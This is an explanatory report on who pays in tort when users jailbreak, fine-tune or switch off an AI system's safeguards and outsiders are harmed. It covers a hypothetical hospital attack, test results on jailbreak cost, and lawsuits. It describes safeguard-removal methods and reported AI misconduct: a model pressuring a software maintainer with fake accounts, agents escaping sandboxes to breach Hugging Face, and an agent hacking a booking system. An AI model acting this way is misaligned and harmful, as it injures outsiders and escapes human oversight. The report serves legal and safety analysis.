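# Who pays when users remove an AI system's safeguards and outsiders are harmed

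## What does it mean to remove an AI system's safeguards, and who could be asked to pay?

An AI system's safeguards are the measures that limit what it will do. Some are built into the model, as when its developer (the organisation that trained and released it) teaches it to refuse certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as filters, monitoring, or a rule that a person must approve an action first. Users sometimes defeat these measures, and this can harm an outsider, a person or organisation that never used the system or agreed to any contract about it. Tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful or injurious conduct, mostly determines who must compensate the outsider. In the United States, where most of the litigation and commentary comes from, tort law is largely state law. Judges made most of it case by case, and they have only begun to apply it to general-purpose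 AI.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard, because each one fails some of the time. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with advisers from 30 countries, compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

A model learns to refuse requests through training. Human raters score its answers, and the developer trains it to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Further training on known attacks makes its safeguards harder to bypass. The developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, so the model has less dangerous information to refuse to provide.

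Other safeguards operate around the running product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filters on what goes in and what comes out, monitoring of users' activity for signs of abuse, and human approval of decisions. It also lists sandboxing, which confines an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) so that it cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit a computer's files. Other measures help trace misuse afterwards, such as watermarks in AI-made images, or prepare society to cope with it, such as a hospital's plan for working through a cyberattack. Users who want a system to do something forbidden mostly target the safeguards built in through training and those around the running product.

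### Three ways of removing them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without changing the model itself. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of framing a harmful request as fiction and falsely claiming to be running an authorised safety test. Jailbreaks matter most for hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and which users reach through an app or a programming interface, because the input is usually all that a user can change. The safeguards stay in place for everybody else. Because the input passes through the provider's machines, the provider can also keep a record of it.

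Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of data. People do it for good reasons, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo the training that produced the refusals, and it costs little compared with building the model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are the most exposed. Fine-tuning one in this way produces a copy without the refusals, which the person who made it can keep or pass on. The developer's filters don't apply to that copy because they run only on the developer's own machines.

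Whoever makes such a copy is a modifier, a term for anyone who alters a model or its safeguards after release. Some modifiers weaken safeguards by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which training on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's refusals. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The altered copy then stays on the provider's machines, so a provider that notices the problem can withdraw it.

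The third way is to disable the protections around the model without changing the model itself. An administrator turns off a filter, stops the logging, expands an agent's permissions, or sets approvals to automatic. The motives are often ordinary, since filters use extra computing power and sandboxing keeps an agent from finishing some tasks. An approval step can also fail without any change in settings, if the person in charge of it trusts the system too much and approves its requests without checking them. Someone who switches off a safeguard normally has some authority over the system, given to them by a business or other organisation.

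### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a user disables an AI model's safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital's computer network, which he could not have done without the model. The network goes down, staff lose the records they need, and a patient is treated too late and suffers a severe, permanent injury. Her damages are $10 million, made up of $6 million in economic losses, such as medical care and lost earnings, and $4 million in non-economic losses, such as pain. She has no good claim against the hospital, because it had taken reasonable care of its network. The user has $0.5 million in assets.

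In the jailbreak version, he holds an ordinary account with a developer that hosts its own model. He words his requests to get past the refusals and filters, and the model, running on the developer's computers, does its part of the attack.

In the fine-tuning version, he downloads an open-weight model from a public repository, retrains it until it no longer refuses, and runs the altered copy on his own machine. If he instead downloaded a copy that a stranger had already altered, the stranger would be the modifier and he would only be the user.

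In the version where the safeguards are switched off, he works for a company that maintains computer networks. His employer has built an agent on another company's hosted model and added a filter, a log that a supervisor reads, and a rule that a second person must approve any command aimed at a network outside the client list. He disables all three with his administrator rights and uses the agent to attack the hospital. The model still has its refusal training, but it does not refuse, because the commands resemble routine maintenance.

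van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar case, in which a bad actor uses a company's AI system to make a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that existing law would hold the company liable. But their company had released the system without reasonably effective safeguards. The hospital case is harder, because safeguards existed and somebody removed them.

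### The possible payers

Several businesses can stand between the user and the developer. Williams and colleagues describe a chain from suppliers of computing power and data, through developers, hosting services and modifiers, to app stores and users. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, matches precautions to the parties that could take them. An insurer or a public fund could also be asked to pay, even though neither had done anything wrong.

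| Possible payer | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the target; sometimes the safeguards too | His own purpose |
| Modifier, if someone else | The altered copy or the changed setting | Its own changes; often little about how the developer built the model |
| Deploying business (puts the model into a product or its own work) | Filters, permissions, approval steps, staff access | Activity inside its own system, if it keeps logs |
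| Hosting company | Whether a model stays available; access, if it also runs the model | Use of the model, if it runs it; otherwise little beyond the files and downloads |
| Developer | Training, testing and the form of release; for a hosted model, filters and accounts as well | Users' inputs and fine-tuning attempts on a hosted model; almost nothing once people run copies of an open-weight one |
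| Insurer | Price, conditions and exclusions of the policy | What the policyholder discloses, and later the claim |
| Public fund | Who qualifies and for how much | The claim, after the injury |

Hosting companies and developers have more control over a model that runs on a company's machines than over one that users download. A repository that stores files for download can take a model down, but copies survive elsewhere, and it cannot see how people use them. Partnership on AI notes that a company that runs the model on its own machines can monitor use much as an app maker can. A developer can check users' identities, watch for jailbreaks and suspend accounts if its model is hosted, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model or make anyone install a correction.

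One party can hold more than one of these positions. In the jailbreak version, the developer is also the hosting company, and in the fine-tuning version, the user is also the modifier.

Contracts can shift the cost among these parties. Terms of service may include an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's liability, and Williams and colleagues point out that either side may be the one making the promise. The patient signed nothing, so the clause does not limit her claim. It affects only who bears the cost after someone has paid her, and an indemnity from a man with $0.5 million is worth at most that amount.

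An insurer pays because somebody bought a policy, and liability policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder caused on purpose. Public money is another possible source of payment. Ramakrishnan cites a 2019 proposal by Jin Yoshikawa for universal no-fault social insurance, which would replace most lawsuits over the AI injuries it covered.

### The legal terms

The patient's claim against any of the others depends on a few terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines for members of the US Congress.

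Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claim requires a duty, which is a legal obligation to take care towards the person harmed. Everyone owes a general duty not to injure other people or damage their property through carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that this duty does not come from contract, so it protects outsiders too. A breach is conduct that falls short of the duty.

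The breach must also be both a factual and a proximate cause of the injury. It is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause if the connection is direct enough, as a matter of public policy, to justify liability, and courts usually look at whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. Courts readily hear negligence claims for bodily injury but are less willing to hear them for purely financial loss, so the hospital would have more trouble recovering lost revenue than the patient would have recovering her medical bills.

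Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Its main form here is products liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defect, meaning a dangerous flaw the product already had at the time of sale. That timing matters when a user has since altered the product. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, and Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

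Damages are the money a court awards. Compensatory damages aim to compensate the injured person for economic and non-economic losses, though statutes sometimes cap them. Punitive damages are added to punish especially bad conduct. The user in the hospital case could owe both because he attacked on purpose. In the switched-off version, his employer would ordinarily not be automatically liable, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and attacking a hospital was not part of his. To recover from the employer, the patient would have to show that it was itself careless, perhaps by letting one person disable every check.

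### Fault and money

The user is most at fault and least able to pay. If he hands over everything he owns, the patient receives $500,000 of her $10 million in damages. A larger judgment would hardly have deterred him, since he cannot lose more than he has. She may also be unable to find him. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the victim of an AI-assisted theft may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. In the fine-tuning version, no provider has a record of what he did.

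The developer can probably pay, but it did not attack the hospital. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and someone deliberately undid that work. The argument for holding the developer liable is that it built the capability the attacker used and chose how to release it. A business is also often better able than an injured individual to bear a loss or insure against it. The Congressional Research Service gives this as one reason for strict liability on sellers.

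Ramakrishnan objects to making developers pay even when they took reasonable care. Much of a model's benefit goes to others, so a developer that paid for all the misuse and collected only part of the benefit would hold back capabilities that are useful on balance. A negligence rule lets courts weigh those benefits.

The strength of the claim against the developer depends heavily on what it could have done, which differs between the versions. The developer had a chance to notice the jailbreak as it happened. When the employee switched off the checks, his employer was better placed to stop him, though the developer was still running the model. In the fine-tuning version, the developer could do nothing after the download, so a claim has to rest on how it built and tested the model and on its decision to publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should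 be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

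## How easily do safeguards come off, and can developers prevent it?

A claim against the developer depends heavily on whether the developer could have foreseen that somebody would remove the safeguards, and whether it could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost. Since 2025, government testers, independent researchers and developers have published evidence on both questions, and the answers differ between hosted and open-weight models.

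### How long a jailbreak takes

The longest public record for hosted models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

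Bypassing safeguards had become much harder, though. Testers needed 10 minutes to get requests about biological misuse past one leading model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. With a model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The improvement did not reach every model or every kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the testing team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among recent models from different providers, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in defences rather than to smarter models. In a public attack competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray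 Swan AI, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. A developer with weak safeguards would therefore have trouble arguing that better ones were not technically possible.

Testers have kept breaking newer AI systems. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the institute's staff later took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Such test results may become scarcer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

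For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four hosted models. It estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

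These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held back some of the attacks it knew about. The news site Forkast reported that the UK institute had found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so human experts can still jailbreak a model that withstands FAR.AI's tests. The user in the hospital case, who has $0.5 million, could afford even $14,000.

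Because results like these are public, a provider can hardly claim surprise when a user jailbreaks its model. The evidence on safer design is more useful to the patient because it separates careful developers from careless ones. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known type of attack that other developers already defended against. It has compiled those defences into a proposed minimum standard. The standard doesn't bind any court, but a developer that fell short of it would have to explain why it lacked defences its competitors used.

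OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the Sol model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones but also hinder legitimate users. The UK institute thinks misuse may be easier to block in areas with few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity has many, since a company testing its own network may ask a model for the same help as an attacker. A court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care would have to weigh the blocked legitimate work against the attacks prevented.

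### What a provider can do after a jailbreak

A provider keeps control of a hosted model even after a successful jailbreak. OpenAI scans certain conversations as they happen and blocks unsafe output. Other automated systems look across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. An attack on a hospital network takes many steps, so the provider has several chances to notice it and suspend the account. Any records it keeps may later help the patient find the user. OpenAI has also trained a later model, GPT-6 Astra, so that its behaviour can change for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI reports that this model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

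The provider can fix the weakness for everyone at once. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes its safeguards and tests them again. It made several updates after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept the UK institute from checking how well the final version worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A reporting channel costs little to set up compared with training a model, and a developer would find it hard to defend not having one.

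As a last resort, the provider can withdraw the model. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Three days after the launch, the US government barred non-citizens from using the model, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell citizens from non-citizens. It restored access on July 1 with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts. A provider can evidently shut off a hosted model within days even when it knows very little about its users.

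Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. A defendant in the hospital case could make the same argument to deny factual cause, because the attack might have happened anyway if the user could have got equal help elsewhere.

### Why safeguards on open-weight models come off

A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but people who download the model can run it without the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

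Refusals are trained into the model itself, so a user cannot simply leave them out. But refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves intact much of what it learned earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a wrapper around the model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can remove that wrapper. Developers have tried to make refusals and similar safeguards more resistant to tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters.

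Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. The developer of a popular open-weight model would find it very hard to argue that it did not foresee people removing the model's refusals.

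The UK institute broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones, but in about the same time as poorly defended hosted ones. Developers of open-weight models, unlike those of hosted ones, cannot respond once a problem is found. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say had more than three million downloads a month. A jailbreak of an open-weight model also keeps working, so one that is shared can enable misuse indefinitely, as FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

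Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Safeguards lost by accident

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether safeguards survive harmless fine-tuning, using WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia text. Some of the models had undergone circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. That protection quickly stopped working, although nothing in the fine-tuning text concerned those topics.

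A business that weakens its model in this way may never find out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss the loss. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have produced similar failures in hosted models through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell. Such a business did nothing malicious, so an outsider who sued it would have to argue that it should have retested the model's refusals before using it. The developer could make retesting more likely by warning its customers and supplying a suitable test.

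### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that removing its refusals would expose little of it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on a filtered one. The strictest filter dropped every document that a keyword list flagged as possibly relevant to biological weapons, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

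The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They started with a published four-option multiple-choice test on which choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format that hid the alternative answers. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

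The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not restore the knowledge either.

Computing would still cost an attacker little, since each of these runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Good training text may be the main obstacle. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. They concede that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

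The results come from small, text-only models that are weaker than other open models of their size. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work on precise technical knowledge but not on tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite another team that found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

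The most important limit for the hospital case is the subject matter. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit a model's offensive hacking skills, because those skills overlap so closely with the ones defenders need. The patient therefore could not yet argue that filtering is a proven safer design for a model that helped attack a computer network. Her argument would be stronger in a case about a biological weapon, though even then she would be relying on experiments with small models.

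### Staged and restricted release

A developer can also limit who gets a model, and when. In a staged release, it first gives access to a limited group, watches for unexpected uses, and changes its safeguards or plans before expanding the release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer widens access to more capable models only when credible evidence shows that it can manage the risks. At the US government's request, OpenAI previewed its hosted model GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026 before releasing it widely, and it still reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. The company has said that government control of access should not become the long-term default.

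Staging an open-weight release helps only until the developer publishes the weights. Before then, the developer can ask testers to tamper with the model and see what it can do afterward, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for judging the real risk. In a lawsuit, these tests would be evidence that the developer took care, but they could also hurt its case if they showed that the safeguards came off easily and the developer then published the model anyway. Keeping the weights private would be the most effective precaution, but it would lose whatever benefits open release brings.

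### Safeguards that someone is allowed to switch off

Researchers have published much less about people who turn off protections using permissions they already hold. An administrator can do this as quickly as changing a setting. Some of this flexibility is deliberate. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow OpenAI's own policy on high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that sets when the model must stop and ask the user. A business deploying the model can customise the confirmation policy. In OpenAI's tests, the Sol model scored 0.98 out of 1 on confirming financial transactions and 0.93 on general confirmations. Those tests had a confirmation policy in place, so they don't show how the model behaves when a business loosens it.

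The employer can take most of the useful precautions. It can split administrator rights so that no single person can disable every check, and store logs where the people being logged cannot delete them. The developer can keep its own filters and monitoring running on the hosted model, where the customer cannot turn them off, though the employee's commands in the hospital case might get past those too.

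The employer's records would probably identify him. A jailbreaker would have an account, though perhaps under a false name. Developers have no record of how their open-weight models are used, but Casper and colleagues describe early research on tracing where models come from and how they spread. That could help the patient find out whose model the attacker used, but not who the attacker was.

| Route | Cost of removal | Visibility to the developer | Available precautions | Traceability of the user |
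|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a hosted model | From 10 minutes to over seven hours of expert time; from $24 to over $14,000 in automated tests | High, since every request passes through the provider's computers, but a harmful request can look innocent | Layered filters, monitoring across conversations, suspension of accounts, patches, withdrawal of the model | Fair: account and usage records, if the provider kept them and the details are genuine |
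| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Low for refusals, often a few hundred steps or fewer; possibly tens of thousands of dollars where filtering has kept the knowledge out | Almost none after the download | Only before release: filtered training data, tampering tests, staged release, or keeping the weights private | Poor: the developer has no record of use |
| Switching off protections around a model | Close to nothing for someone with administrator rights | Partial: the developer of a hosted model sees the requests but often not the customer's own settings | Divided administrator rights, protected logs, provider filters that customers cannot remove | Good, if the employer's logs survive |

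## What do the incidents and lawsuits so far show?

Hackers have gotten past AI systems' safeguards and used the systems against outsiders. Victims of chatbot users have sued the developers, but these lawsuits hardly overlap with the hacking incidents. In most of the lawsuits, the plaintiffs say the safeguards were so weak that users could get past them with little effort.

### The incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its hosted model Claude for a spying campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers jailbroke the model by posing as a security firm and hiding the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got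 into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the organisations.

The campaign resembles the jailbreak version of the hospital case. Anthropic's monitoring detected it, but only after some of the break-ins. The victims would have little hope of collecting damages from hackers working for a foreign government, so Anthropic is the obvious defendant. But the victims' losses would be mostly financial, which would weaken a negligence claim.

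In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked at least as often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

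Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, but leaving the model connected to the internet is harder to defend. If the maintainer had suffered a loss, the strongest claim would probably have been against whoever set up the test, because they knew the safeguards were off and chose the other barriers.

OpenAI was running the test itself in the third incident, also in July 2026. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, a lawsuit against five AI companies, four nonprofits allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform. They also allege that OpenAI took days to find out. The platform was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. OpenAI cannot blame an outside user for the harm, because none was involved.

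An agent can also harm an outsider while doing an ordinary errand. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a developer has blamed a user for getting round its safeguards more directly than in any other lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

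The plaintiffs rely partly on strict products liability. They argue that ChatGPT is a product and that it was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

OpenAI responded in a November 2025 court filing, quoted by Futurism, that blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". It argued that he had broken the terms of service by using ChatGPT while underage. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* notes that the company's usage policies also prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's lawyers also said ChatGPT had pointed him to support resources more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions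 to get past the warnings.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". The family accuses OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given Adam the idea for the pretext he used. If a jury accepted that, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the workaround was unforeseeable misuse.

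The case has moved slowly since then. In a San Francisco Superior Court order of February 3, 2026 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a single judge could take them over, and did not rule on who was to blame for Adam's death. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers expected to add four newly filed suits to the group. No reported ruling has yet addressed the argument that Adam misused the product.

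Much of that argument depends on Adam being both the user and the victim. The patient in the hospital case never accepted any terms of service, so she cannot have broken them. A jury may also reduce damages for a plaintiff's own fault, but she has none. OpenAI could still blame the user in her case, but by arguing that his crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends an earlier party's responsibility.

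The evidence about monitoring does carry over, because a developer whose system had repeatedly flagged the user would struggle to say that it had no warning. But the patient would need those flags to show a danger to other people, and flags that a user might hurt himself would not necessarily do that. The developer could cite refusals and warnings like the 100 referrals as evidence that it took care.

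### Killings and threats

The suit over Suzanne Adams's death belongs to the same group as *Raine*. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed Adams, who was 83, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The other defendants are OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 20 unidentified employees and investors; Soelberg's estate is not a defendant (So, 2025).

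The bank acting as her executor says ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking, in a passage that Courthouse News quoted. The bank doesn't accuse him of tricking the system. If the model went along with him from the start, as the bank claims, a developer cannot easily blame the user for removing safeguards.

Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI, in federal court, over the suicide. The state case concerns the killing. Daily Journal (2026) reported that on April 13, 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. Since both estates blame OpenAI, OpenAI is the party with a reason to ask a jury to assign part of the fault to Soelberg.

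In *Gates v. OpenAI*, a North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* dates the filing to early November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix list it among suits from October 14. According to the husband, his wife asked about a poisonous plant and said she wanted to protect herself because he might feed it to her. Screenshots in the court file reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much could kill and how to hide it. ChatGPT told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

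This claim comes closest to a jailbreak of all those brought by outsiders, if the talk of self-protection was a pretext. But the husband says that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him, so by his own account she may have believed what she typed. Prosecutors dropped an attempted murder charge against her in April, citing insufficient evidence. A civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge, but he would still have to show that somebody poisoned him and that ChatGPT's answers contributed. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

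In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman suing under a pseudonym alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported her claim that he produced false clinical-style reports describing her as dangerous and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order awarded no damages, but the logs may help her prove what he did and what OpenAI could have seen. The developer of an open-weight model could not block the user or supply chat logs if someone were harmed by an altered copy.

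The suits over mass shootings focus on what OpenAI knew. Families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the company was negligent because it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not alert the authorities, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The flag makes it harder for OpenAI to argue in the Tumbler Ridge case that it could not have known, but a court could still find that it had no legal duty to report the risk.

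### Images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, asked it to undress real people in photographs, and it often complied. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring the dispute there.

Other users made the images of St. Clair, so she was harmed much as an outsider would be. But she had an account on X and had accepted a contract that xAI could invoke against her. Very large services may have this argument against many of the people their users harm.

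Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that the person who made abusive images of them used another company's app that ran on xAI's technology. If they are right, that company could have added its own filters, and xAI could have made safeguards a condition of access.

The plaintiffs in these suits complain that xAI provided too little protection in the first place, so they do not need to allege that anyone defeated a safeguard. In January 2026 X announced that it had restricted Grok's editing of real people's images. In a US federal court, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later fix to prove that a defendant was at fault, but they can use it to show that the fix was feasible if the defendant disputes this.

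### The suits over the Hugging Face breach

Two lawsuits brought by nonprofits concern the breach. In September 2026 a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The four nonprofits in *Irreplaceable Education Fund*, who sued in November, also cite other incidents, including an unauthorised entry into an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

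Neither suit is likely to compensate a victim. The November plaintiffs ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can use that law to obtain injunctions and recover money they have lost to a defendant, but not to collect damages. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff. The November complaint also cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for its share offering that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

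More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, Axios reported. Eight of them sued the company on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about the breach and say that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Any fines would normally go to the states rather than to the people harmed, but the suits may bring out internal documents that later plaintiffs can use.

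### A provider sues the people who got past its safeguards

In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' login details that had leaked online and used them to get into AI services Microsoft hosts. Microsoft says the group then changed what the services would do and sold access to others, with instructions for making harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

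Microsoft divides the group into people who built the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make the images. The first two categories are modifiers, who may never have chosen a victim. Microsoft could trace some people in the group because they had to connect to its computers.

The suit seeks remedies for Microsoft, not for the celebrities or the customers whose details the group used. It still gives an idea of how a developer might seek recourse, the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover money from someone else who is liable. Finding four people took the resources of one of the world's largest companies, and collecting from defendants in four jurisdictions would also be difficult.

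### What the courts have decided

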